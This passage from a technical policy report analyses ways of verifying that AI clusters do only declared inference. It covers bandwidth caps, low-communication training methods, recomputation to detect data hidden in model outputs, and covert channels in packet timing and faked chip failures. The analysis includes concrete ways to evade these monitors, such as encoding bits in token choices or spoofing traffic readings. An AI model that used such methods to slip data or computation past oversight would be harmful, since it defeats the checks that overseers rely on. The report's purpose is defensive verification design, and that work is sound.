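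All three kinds of inference stayed below one megabyte per second, apart from the initial loading of the model. Images came closest to the limit, with traffic peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second at a rate of one image every two seconds. Video produced less traffic because each clip takes so much computation that there are long gaps between transfers.

Image generation looks harder to fit under the cap at the scale of a rack. Eighteen such clusters, or 72 chips, would peak at up to 13 megabytes per second, and newer chips would generate images faster. The proposed threshold suits the small cluster that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, and they say it is specific to that setup. It is slightly below even their estimate for text on a 72-chip node.

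They also tried to get a training run past the monitor with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method. The two nodes each trained alone for 500 steps before merging their results. This cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor easily detected. Under a hard cap of one megabyte per second, the 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer.

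Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose two alarms, one for sustained traffic above one megabyte per second and one for more than two gigabytes in an hour. The hourly limit averages about 560 kilobytes per second, so it is stricter over long periods. They also propose a hard cap of one megabyte per second. In a negotiation, the verifier would start from a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second (125 kilobytes to 1.25 megabytes per second), and an owner who could show a need for more might get a higher limit.

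The experiment shows that ordinary training and ordinary inference are easy to tell apart when the owner reports honestly, but it is much weaker evidence about a dishonest owner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable", because the owner controls both the software and the machines it measures. The monitor also left out secondary network cards and management networks. It took readings every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, a weakness that a hard cap would not have.

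Their models were small, and a production cluster may divide a model among chips in several ways at once, with different traffic patterns. They did not test reinforcement learning or adapters, both of which may need much less communication than full training. They also did not test the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time. They are confident in the general conclusion but less so in the individual numbers, which seems right for a test of this size.

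### Loading models through a narrow link

Even a compliant owner has to exceed a tight cap when loading a model. In the experiment, loading caused a large spike in traffic before inference began. Real clusters have the same pattern on a larger scale. Cankaya cites figures from DeepSeek's file system, where storage traffic averages about three gigabytes per second but peaks at about 40.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three remedies. The verifier could limit the total over a longer period, allow rare bursts, or pass the weights through a trusted server that checks them against a list of approved models. The first two are simple but allow much more bandwidth. A rack allowed to load one terabyte a day can average almost 12 megabytes per second, about twelve times the proposed cap, and the verifier does not know what the terabyte contains.

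The trusted server is better because the extra bandwidth carries only approved weights. Clymer proposes a similar arrangement, in which declared models are sent over a fast channel that does not count toward the cap. This channel should carry data only into the cluster. The server also has to be guarded because it holds the owner's most valuable data, so adding one makes a cap less simple, and simplicity is what makes a cap attractive.

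### Images, video and agents that use computers

Clymer justified the tightest cap by noting that AI agents need to output only text, not stream video. Many users now want more than text. An ordinary video stream of five megabits per second uses 625 kilobytes per second, so a rack capped at one megabyte per second could receive only one stream. At 125 megabytes per second, it could receive 200. An agreement could reserve certain racks for images and video and give them a looser cap, but this would create more opportunity for hidden work on those racks.

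Agents that operate a computer are harder to fit under a bandwidth cap, because they act on websites and programs and have to see the results. Lucid Computing would keep those websites and programs outside the perimeter. The model would send out a short structured request, such as an instruction to open a page. Software outside would carry it out and return the result as a new prompt, so the rack itself would never connect to the internet.

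The outgoing requests are tiny, but results such as screenshots may be large. If a screenshot takes up 200 kilobytes, a rack capped at 100 kilobytes per second can receive one every two seconds for all its users combined. A text version of the page would usually be much smaller.

Random routing also increases the bandwidth that long tasks need. Lucid Computing wants a router to send every request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it harder for pods to train together. But the new pod has no record of the conversation, so the user's side has to resend the whole history with each request. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. Sending only the new material takes 100,000 tokens, or 400 kilobytes at four bytes each. Resending everything takes about five million tokens, or 20 megabytes. Lucid Computing's cap allows for this, but under Clymer's cap, that one agent's traffic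 would take more than three minutes.

Lucid Computing considers the move to pure inference the heaviest burden on developers. It expects the move to cause little trouble for text generation, but much more for work that relies on running tools alongside the model, keeping sessions open or debugging interactively.

### Splitting prompts from answers

Many operators process prompts and generate answers on separate machines. This is efficient because processing a prompt takes a lot of computation, while generating an answer depends more on how fast the chips can read their memory. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro et al., 2026) describes systems of this kind that span hundreds or thousands of chips and depend critically on the network between them.

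The machines that process the prompt have to send the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far, to the machines that generate the reply. The cache is far larger than the text. At an illustrative 70 kilobytes per token, a 10,000-token prompt produces a 700-megabyte cache, which takes about six seconds to send at 125 megabytes per second and about 12 minutes at one megabyte per second. Even the loosest cap would therefore make it impractical for a busy service to run the two stages in different pods.

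The owner can avoid the problem by keeping both stages inside one perimeter. A single modern rack can hold both, though the owner may lose some of the efficiency of a larger system. DeepSeek's arrangement, as Cankaya describes it, uses four nodes for prompts and 18 for answers, each with eight chips, so the perimeter would have to enclose 176 chips. The cap would then not interfere with inference, but all 176 chips could also train together without being limited by it.

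## Training across racks under a bandwidth cap

A bandwidth cap matters only for training runs that need several perimeters. The largest runs do, because a single rack would take a year or more to train a leading model, and finishing in a few months requires many racks. These racks have to exchange model updates, and with standard methods, any of the proposed caps makes the run impractically slow. Newer methods that communicate much less might work under a loose cap with only a modest slowdown.

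### Gradient traffic in ordinary training

In ordinary training, each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The groups average their gradients before taking the next step, so each one sends and receives about one full gradient per step. For a trillion-weight model, that gradient is a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at the intermediate cap of ten megabytes per second.

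If the computation for a step takes ten seconds, the racks are idle 99.99% of the time and the run takes about 10,000 times as long as the computation alone. Even at 125 megabytes per second, the loosest cap proposed for inference, sending the gradient takes 800 times as long as the computation.

Training clusters have very fast networks for this reason. In one cluster at Imbue, an AI company, each of 4,088 H100 chips could send and receive 400 gigabits per second at the same time. A rack with 72 such connections could send the terabyte in under a third of a second.

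The steps also must run in sequence, because each gradient applies only to the weights the previous step produced. At 28 hours each, 10,000 steps take about 32 years. Clymer makes the same argument for a limit of one kilobyte per second, roughly what might remain for hidden data after output checks. At that rate, a ten-gigabyte gradient takes about four months to send (the post gives six), so a thousand steps take more than three centuries.

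### Critical batch size

A developer could try to take fewer, larger steps. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of examples, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, so the model can learn more from each step. But the gradient only gives the best direction of change from the current weights. Once the estimate is accurate, further examples add little, and the weights have to change before a new gradient is useful. The batch size at which these diminishing returns begin is called the critical batch size.

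A standard approximation relates the batch size *B* to the number of steps and the amount of data:

steps = *S*ₘᵢₙ × (1 + *B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ / *B*)

data = *D*ₘᵢₙ × (1 + *B* / *B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ)

*S*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps needed to reach a given quality, *D*ₘᵢₙ is the least data needed, and *B*꜀ᵣᵢₜ is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum of both. Increasing the batch size further can at most halve the number of steps, while the amount of data needed keeps growing.

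An appendix that the AI system Claude wrote for Clymer's post estimates these quantities for large models. For training on 15 trillion tokens, it puts the critical batch size at 118 million tokens and the minimum number of steps at 127,000. At 28 hours per step, those steps would take about 400 years. Larger runs need more steps, about 268,000 for 60 trillion tokens.

These are long extrapolations, because the formula comes from models with at most 3.3 billion weights and at most 143 billion tokens of data. Nobody has published a measurement for large mixture-of-experts models. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, training would still need 1,270 steps, which would take four years.

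Clymer concludes that larger batches can reduce communication by less than a factor of ten, which seems about right. By the appendix's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s training a conventional model with 300 billion weights would already use a batch 0.4 times the critical size, so larger batches could reduce its steps by at most a factor of 3.5. A mixture-of-experts model the size of DeepSeek's would start with a batch about a twentieth of the critical size, and could cut its steps roughly tenfold by using nearly twice as much data. Either saving would offset only a small part of a 10,000-fold slowdown.

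### How low-communication training works

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe its basic form. All *M* groups start from the same weights θ. Each takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data and ends with slightly different weights θₘ. The groups then average their changes,

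Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θₘ),

and use Δ much as they would use an ordinary gradient, to update the shared model. They exchange one set of changes every *H* steps instead of a gradient at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Compressing the changes reduces it further.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that combined both savings and was the largest of its kind when its results appeared in March 2026. Volunteers trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, and a blockchain system scored contributions and rewarded useful ones. Each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips and exchanged weight changes every 30 steps. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at 14 bits each, and carried most of the remainder over to later rounds. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits would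 have taken 146 times as much data, and exchanging a full 32-bit gradient at every step would have taken about 4,400 times as much.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant could upload at most 110 megabits (about 14 megabytes) per second, which is close to the intermediate cap. At the stated compression, one participant's update is about two gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, about twice the reported average. The compression ratio is therefore a safer basis for extrapolation than the reported communication time.

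### The published record

The table shows the main published runs, with scores on the MMLU exam for the three that used the internet.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Groups | Exchange | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | every 100 steps, 8 bits per number | MMLU 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | every step, compressed | MMLU 24.2 |
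| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20, average 17 | every 30 steps, 146-fold compression | MMLU 67.1 |
| Google, 5B | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | a different part of the model at each step, the whole model every 24 | text tests 69.8, ordinary training 70.1 |
| Google, 9B | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 | same method | about equal to ordinary training |

Google's results are the best evidence on quality because its researchers trained the same models with and without the low-communication method. The five-billion-weight model scored almost the same either way on tests of text and images, and the low-communication version needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Small mixture-of-experts models, with up to 3.8 billion weights active per token, also did about as well with either method.

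A blog post on *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links that carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second (250 to 625 megabytes per second). In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 (about 105 megabytes per second), slightly below the loosest cap proposed for a single rack.

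Covenant-72B is much larger, but the evidence on its quality is weaker. On MMLU, it slightly outscored two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 (65.5) and Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6), which was trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below K2's 82.9 and Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-weight model in the ordinary way, so the effect of reduced communication on quality at that size is unknown.

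The other two internet runs did worse. Psyche Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and INTELLECT-1 scored below Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text. These low scores may have causes other than the communication method, but they show that low-communication training does not reliably produce a good model.

All of these runs are small compared with those of leading models. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which one modern rack could perform in about 18 days without exchanging data with other racks. The leading models of 2025 took roughly 20 to 200 times as many. The published runs are therefore ones that a prover could carry out inside one perimeter, and they provide little evidence about the larger runs that a cap is meant to obstruct.

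The methods are improving, however. Covenant-72B had about seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared in late 2024, but its participants spent only 70 seconds per round on communication, compared with 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1. Companies also have commercial reasons to continue this research. Large clusters often lose time to broken chips, and they lose less when groups of chips work more independently. In a Google simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, compared with 88% for training split across eight independent groups. A verifier should therefore expect better low-communication methods to appear even if no one is trying to cheat.

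### A tenfold slowdown at ten megabytes per second

Covenant-72B's figures allow a rough estimate for a model with a trillion weights. At 32 bits per weight, a full set of changes is four terabytes, which 146-fold compression reduces to about 27 gigabytes. Sending that at ten megabytes per second takes about 46 minutes. If each of the 30 steps between exchanges takes ten seconds, a rack computes for only 5 minutes between transfers, so the run takes about ten times as long as it would on an unrestricted network.

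The same calculation for the other caps gives very different results:

| Cap per rack | Time to send one update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 3.2 days | about 900 times |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | about 90 times |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | about 10 times |
| 125 MB/s | 3.7 minutes | about 1.7 times |

Only the tightest cap comes close to the thousandfold slowdown that a verifier would want if 0.1% of the world's computing power were undeclared. A cap of one megabyte per second nearly achieves the hundredfold slowdown needed if 1% were undeclared, and a cap of ten megabytes per second falls short of both targets. A tenfold slowdown would still stretch a three-month training run to two and a half years, which might be useful during a temporary agreement.

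The estimate could be too low or too high. It counts only outgoing data, but in Covenant-72B every participant also downloaded the others' updates. With 20 racks under the same cap, those downloads would total about 520 gigabytes per round and take more than 14 hours, raising the slowdown from about 10 times to more than 170. That total depends heavily on how the racks combine their updates, and not every method requires each rack to download every update. The slowdown could also be smaller than estimated if the racks send data while their chips compute, as Google's system does. If sending and computing overlapped completely, a cap of 125 megabytes per second would cause no slowdown in this calculation.

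The number of racks is another uncertainty. Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 updates at once, and Google's main tests used eight groups, whereas a large cluster could have a thousand racks or more. A modern rack can process about 500,000 tokens in ten seconds with a conventional trillion-weight model, so a thousand racks would process 500 million tokens in a ten-second step. That is about four times the estimated critical batch size for a run on 15 trillion tokens, and ordinary training would waste much of the work. Low-communication methods may behave differently, but the published tests are far smaller. The tenfold figure should probably be read as covering only communication, not any loss of quality that would require a longer run.

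### Models too large for one pod

Lucid Computing's estimate is much higher because the company considers a much larger model. It assumes that the current frontier model has six trillion weights and considers how hard it would be to train one with 60 trillion. Under the company's cap of 125 megabytes per second and its other restrictions, training would need at least 350 times as many chip-hours as on an unrestricted network.

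Most of the difference comes from memory. Training stores other numbers alongside each weight, and the analysis allows eight bytes per weight in total, so a 60-trillion-weight model needs 480 terabytes. One of the company's pods has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, or 30.5 terabytes including slower memory, so a single copy of the model has to be spread over at least 16 pods. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between complete copies of a model but not the traffic within a copy, which here also has to cross the capped links.

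The calculation has three parts:

1. **The cap.** As the model processes a token, intermediate results cross from one pod to the next 15 times, and another 15 times on the way back. At about 33 kilobytes per crossing and 12,000 tokens per second for each pod, the traffic is about 12 gigabytes per second per pod, 94 times the cap.
2. **Random routing.** Because the router picks pods at random, a message meant for a particular part of the model reaches a pod that holds it only about once in 16 attempts, which raises the factor to about 1,500.
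3. **Compression.** The analysis assumes that a prover might compress the intermediate results fourfold. That brings the factor down to a little over 370, and the company rounds it to a floor of 350.

The analysis describes a training run that would take 440 unrestricted pods about three months. At the lower estimate, the same run under the cap would take 10,000 pods about four years, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

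The floor falls to about 140 if two further techniques, both unproven at this scale, work as well as the analysis supposes. Random routing also helps only if the owner cannot choose which pods each router serves; otherwise, the estimate could fall as low as about 25. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that auditors control these assignments and change them at random from time to time. Other assumptions, such as perfect overlap between sending and computing and no time lost to faults, favour the prover. The company's central estimates are between 1,500 and 8,000.

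Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it has an interest in a favourable result. As with the company's traffic figures, an AI system produced the analysis. Nobody has yet tried to defeat the design. The reasoning from memory to traffic is sound, though, and anyone can repeat the calculation with other figures. At ten megabytes per second instead of 125, the floor would be over 4,000.

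The estimate does not cover models that fit in one pod. At eight bytes per weight, a pod's memory could hold the training state of a model with roughly 1.7 to 3.8 trillion weights. The company says its cap and router would still keep such models from training efficiently across several pods, but Covenant-72B's figures give reason to doubt this. For a trillion-weight model, the cap of 125 megabytes per second causes less than a twofold slowdown on outgoing traffic, so any further protection would have to come from the router or from incoming traffic. The design is much stronger against a new generation of very large models than against continued training at or below the current size.

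### Reinforcement learning and Clymer's three measures

Bandwidth caps are less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of it is inference. Largely for this reason, Clymer judged that the prototypes of early 2026 would probably be ineffective and that, without stronger measures, training "would hardly slow at all". Lucid Computing's estimate does not conflict with this, because it covers only the pre-training of models larger than today's. A cap should therefore help a government more if it mainly fears the next large pre-training run than if it fears further reinforcement learning on existing models.

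Clymer proposed three measures, any one of which would probably make training impractical with the algorithms of the time:

- **Account for more than 95% of the computation.** The verifier estimates how much computation or memory the declared inference needs and compares it with what the chips can provide. Less than 5% would then be left for hidden work.
- **Wipe memory every few minutes.** At 100 kilobytes per second, only 30 megabytes can enter a rack in five minutes, so a wipe would erase a large undeclared model before it had finished loading.
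- **Keep covert capacity below 0.01% of output.** This is a hundredth of what existing prototypes left, and too little for any reinforcement learning method that Clymer had seen published.

The 95% threshold rests on Clymer's guess that a government might hide about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres. Clymer noted that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of up to 15%. A prover with that many secret chips gains little from misusing another 5% in declared clusters. If undeclared chips make up only 0.1%, as in Plan A's optimistic case, misusing the same 5% would give the prover about 50 times as much computing power as its secret chips. The verifier would then have to account for about 99.9% of the computation to remove the incentive to cheat.

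These measures might take a year to put in place, and Clymer expected them to gain a year or more after that. Governments would have about two years to develop sturdier protections, such as security features built into the chips.

Clymer at first considered it an open question whether anyone could build such checks quickly, since no prototype had reached any of the three thresholds. In a note added later, after more thought and conversations with others, Clymer believed that development at short notice was feasible and expected some of the measures to reach the prototype stage within a few months. Clymer considered recomputing outputs and accounting for memory the most likely to work. The note doesn't cite a working demonstration, so the change reflects expert opinion, and Clymer's original assessment took about a week.

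## Checking that permitted traffic carries nothing else

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a cluster, whatever the data contains. But a server could still hide data in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1, a technique called steganography. To detect this, a verifier can rerun the declared model on the same prompt and compare the answers. This recomputation can limit hidden data to well under 1% of the output, and newer methods may prevent nearly all of it. But large clusters send out so much text that even a fraction of a percent is enough to carry most experimental results.

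### Recording and recomputing traffic

In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and the prover must later reveal a random sample of the records inside a secure facility. The prover also keeps a list of which hashes belong to which prompts and answers, and supplies the settings it used. Machines in the facility then run the declared model on each sampled prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.

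The recording device is deliberately simple. It doesn't track where one file ends and the next begins, and it sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side notes when a hash arrives.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the two sides have to investigate. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so the prover has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet.

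The prover can hide data from such a check in two ways. It can send answers that would clearly fail and hope the verifier doesn't pick them. Or it can stay within the differences the verifier tolerates, in which case checking more answers doesn't help.

### How much can hide in normal variation

The verifier has to tolerate some differences because repeated runs of a model don't always produce the same output. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. If the verifier has the random seed, it can repeat the choice, but small rounding differences in the chips sometimes change the result.

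In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed to measure how often its output varied. At about 95% of the points in the text, every run that reached that point produced the same next token. At nearly all the other points, the runs split between two tokens. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment, the runs agreed at 99.8% of points, so most of the variation in GPT-4o mini's output probably came from the conditions in a busy data centre.

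They describe data hiding as a game between a "warden" and an attacker who controls the inference server and has a partner outside. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the model weights, and has to hide it in an answer. The warden then flags the answer or lets it through. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and the partner recovers the whole string. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning little higher than 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing the string.

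The limit on hidden data comes from counting the answers the warden would accept. If it would accept *aₜ* different tokens at position *t*, an answer can hide at most

log₂ *a*₁ + log₂ *a*₂ + log₂ *a*₃ + … bits.

A position with only one acceptable token can't carry hidden data, and a position with two can carry one bit. This holds for any method of hiding data, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which method the attacker uses.

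To decide whether to accept a token, the warden estimates how likely rounding errors alone are to have produced it. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 50%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks "cat" if the number is below 0.5, "dog" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "fox" otherwise. If the number is 0.4999, the software should pick "cat", but a tiny rounding error could lead to "dog". "Fox" would be very suspicious. Many systems instead add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest result. For these systems, the warden estimates how likely a rounding error is to have given the recorded token the highest result.

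For this check, the model can process the prompt and the recorded answer together in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer again token by token.

The scores alone were imperfect. With the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, tied with thousands of very unlikely ones. The researchers therefore added a second test, which checks whether a low-scoring token is among the model's top few choices. Their main results used the top eight, so a token that fails the first test but passes the second can carry at most three hidden bits.

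The tests covered four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data was limited to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. A token from this model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so the limit is a little under 0.1 bit per token, or about one bit every twelve tokens. Longer prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

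The paper gives two versions of the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%, while the main text gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The graphs also use percentages, so 0.01% is probably right. At that rate, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers contains a flagged token, whereas at 1% the average answer contains five. Even at the lower rate, one flagged token proves nothing, so the verifier has to look for patterns across many answers. The paper leaves open how best to do that.

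These results also assume that the log is complete, that the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check, and that nothing leaves by other routes. The attacker also can't be able to choose the random seeds, since a server that chose them could hide data in answers that look normal. The researchers had in mind a company protecting its weights from intruders. In an inference-only cluster, the verifier would have to protect the log and the seeds from the owner.

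### What half a percent amounts to

In the paper's example, a model is one terabyte and the data centre sends out "1000Gb" a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to steal the model, or more than 200 days with recomputation. The arithmetic works only if "Gb" means gigabytes, since at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days even without recomputation.

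Half a percent of a terabyte is five gigabytes a day, or about 58 kilobytes per second. That is much too little to steal the model quickly, but it is a lot compared with the results of experiments:

| Item | Size | How many fit in 5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized adapter | 100 MB | 50 |
| Table of 10,000 training runs | 200 KB | 25,000 |
| Code change of 15 lines | 1 KB | 5 million |
| TinyLoRA update, 392 numbers | 784 bytes | 6.4 million |

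Five gigabytes is probably somewhat too high, because the 0.5% is a share of the 17 bits that each token could carry, and ordinary text takes up more space than that. At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text contains 250 billion tokens, which could hide about 2.7 gigabytes. The lower figure hardly changes the comparison.

A single busy rack sends out about 0.2 megabytes of token data per second, so a residue of half a percent is about one kilobyte per second. At that rate, sending out a trillion-weight model would take 32 years, an adapter 28 hours and a short code change one second. The residue is 50 times the 0.01% threshold that Clymer proposed to block hidden reinforcement learning.

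Recomputation does nothing about honest answers that are useful in themselves, such as rollouts that chips elsewhere will use for training.

### Exact recomputation

The half a percent remains because the verifier can't distinguish a rounding difference from a deliberate choice. If it could predict every rounding error, it wouldn't have to tolerate any differences.

Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

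*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this order is usually predictable. It depends on the chip's circuits, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. When these were fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions came from software that lets parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, only some programs for models with compressed integer weights did this.

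A prover who avoids such software can therefore make its answers exactly reproducible by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. The verifier can then require an exact match, which leaves one acceptable token at each position. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the choice of tokens in an answer that passes can carry no hidden data.

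The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one test of the model's attention calculations on a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The main failure was with 100-token inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's software sometimes switches to proprietary code that the program doesn't cover. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor.

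Exact matching can sometimes expose hidden work as well. If a prover adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding errors in the declared answers. But this check is unreliable, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt processing. Exact matching is therefore better evidence of what left the cluster than of whether the chips were doing other work.

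It is still uncertain how well this works for frontier models. Cankaya's program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips did match. The overhead for inference is less of a concern. Cankaya's method needs no software changes, and DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its own software, which gives the same results at any batch size. Earlier software of this kind from Thinking Machines Lab ran about 20% slower.

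### How many bad answers get through

Even with exact matching, the verifier checks only a sample. If a share *p* of all answers are bad and the verifier checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1% of answers are bad, about 460 checks give a 99% chance of detection. If 0.1% are bad, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so it stays the same however large the cluster is.

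Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests a day for a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three modern server processors could do that, but also imitating the rounding of AI chips would take 30 or more.

These figures are less reassuring for small results, because 0.1% of a large service's answers can still hide a lot of data. The AI marketplace OpenRouter handles about two trillion tokens a day. At an average of 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer, that is about 330 million requests. If 0.1% of the answers were bad, about 330,000 answers a day could each hide up to 1.3 kilobytes, for a total of about 425 megabytes. Below that volume, a verifier who checks 3,200 answers a day is less than 96% likely to notice on any given day.

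If the verifier checks a fraction *f* of all answers, a prover can expect to send about 1/*f* bad ones before the verifier catches one:

| Share of answers checked | Bad answers before one is caught, on average | Data they could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (about 3,200 a day in the example) | 100,000 | 130 MB |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 MB |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 13 KB |

If imitating the prover's chips makes the verifier's machines ten times less efficient, checking one answer in 1,000 might require machines with 1% of the cluster's computing power. Checking at that rate would make it very hard to send out a large adapter undetected, but a finding that fits in one answer would still get through 99.9% of the time.

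To have a 10% chance of catching such a finding, enough to deter the prover in the earlier example, the verifier would have to check one answer in ten. Even if the verifier's machines were as efficient as the prover's, this could take computing power equal to several percent of the cluster's, which is a lot but perhaps feasible.

### Timing, packet headers and faked failures

Recomputation covers the content of messages but not the storage and timing channels in the packets that carry them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that removes most of these channels. It sits at the edge of the data centre and handles each packet in three steps:

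- It overwrites the technical fields in each packet's header that the sender can fill in freely. Some need random values for security, so each side first commits to a secret number. They then reveal both numbers and combine them, which means that neither side controls the result.
- It holds packets back and sends them out on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.
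- It computes a hash of the content and sends it to the verifier. A glass splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can check that no secrets leave with the hashes.

Each side can check the other's devices by watching what comes out of them, so the two don't need a processor that both trust.

Some covert channels remain. If the gateway releases packets every hundredth of a second, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry up to 625,000 small packets per release. A sender could encode about 19 bits in the number of packets in each release, or 1,900 bits per second. It could encode far more in the order of packets from different connections. The gateway can mostly close both channels by fixing the number of packets per connection in each release and their order.

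A prover could also fake a chip failure partway through an answer and use the point where the answer breaks off as a signal. A cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 real failures a day, and each break could carry about 13 bits. The table compares these channels for a cluster of this size at full load, with each chip producing 2,000 tokens per second.

| Channel | Rate | Time for 1 TB | Time for 1 KB |
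|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, unchecked | 6.8 Gb/s | 20 minutes | about 1 microsecond |
| Answers, with tolerant recomputation | 40 Mb/s | 2.3 days | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Packet counts on one link, before the fix | 1.9 kb/s | about 130 years | 4 seconds |
| Faked failures | about 1.2 kb a day | 18 million years | 6 days |

Hidden content in answers is by far the largest channel, which is why exact recomputation matters. But even the faked failures could deliver a 250-byte training recipe in less than two days. Cankaya and colleagues accept that trying to block every bit is probably futile. They say a verifier also needs separate checks on what the chips are doing, since hidden computation could send its results in a very short signal.

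The gateway is still a design. The team simulated part of it in software and expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway doesn't limit hidden data coming in, because users can write whatever they like in their prompts. It also has to be the only way for data to leave the building.

### Who trusts the recomputing machine

Matching answers show only that the declared program produced them. The verifier also has to know that the program isn't training a model. If the verifier recomputes the answers on its own machine, it can compare the software and weights with a list that both sides approved in advance. Without such a list the task is much harder, because there is no general method for determining what an arbitrary program does.

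But the prover has reason to fear a machine that the verifier trusts, because it handles the prover's weights, methods and customer data and might leak them. Limiting the machine's outgoing data to one kilobit per second would protect the weights for centuries, but a 250-byte training recipe could leak in two seconds. The verifier has the same difficulty with short findings.

In Cankaya's design, each side puts its own machine in the secure facility. Both machines receive the same data and do the same work, and a verdict leaves the facility only if their results match. The prover's equipment then resends the verdict to remove any signal in its timing, while the verifier checks that the content hasn't changed. A machine designed to leak information could still leak one bit by returning a different result, because the missing verdict is itself a signal. The two sides would have to agree on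 how many mismatches to allow before they investigate.

If the recomputation runs only on the prover's machine, nothing leaks to the verifier, but the verifier can't inspect the program. It learns only that some program turned the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.

### Compartmentalisation

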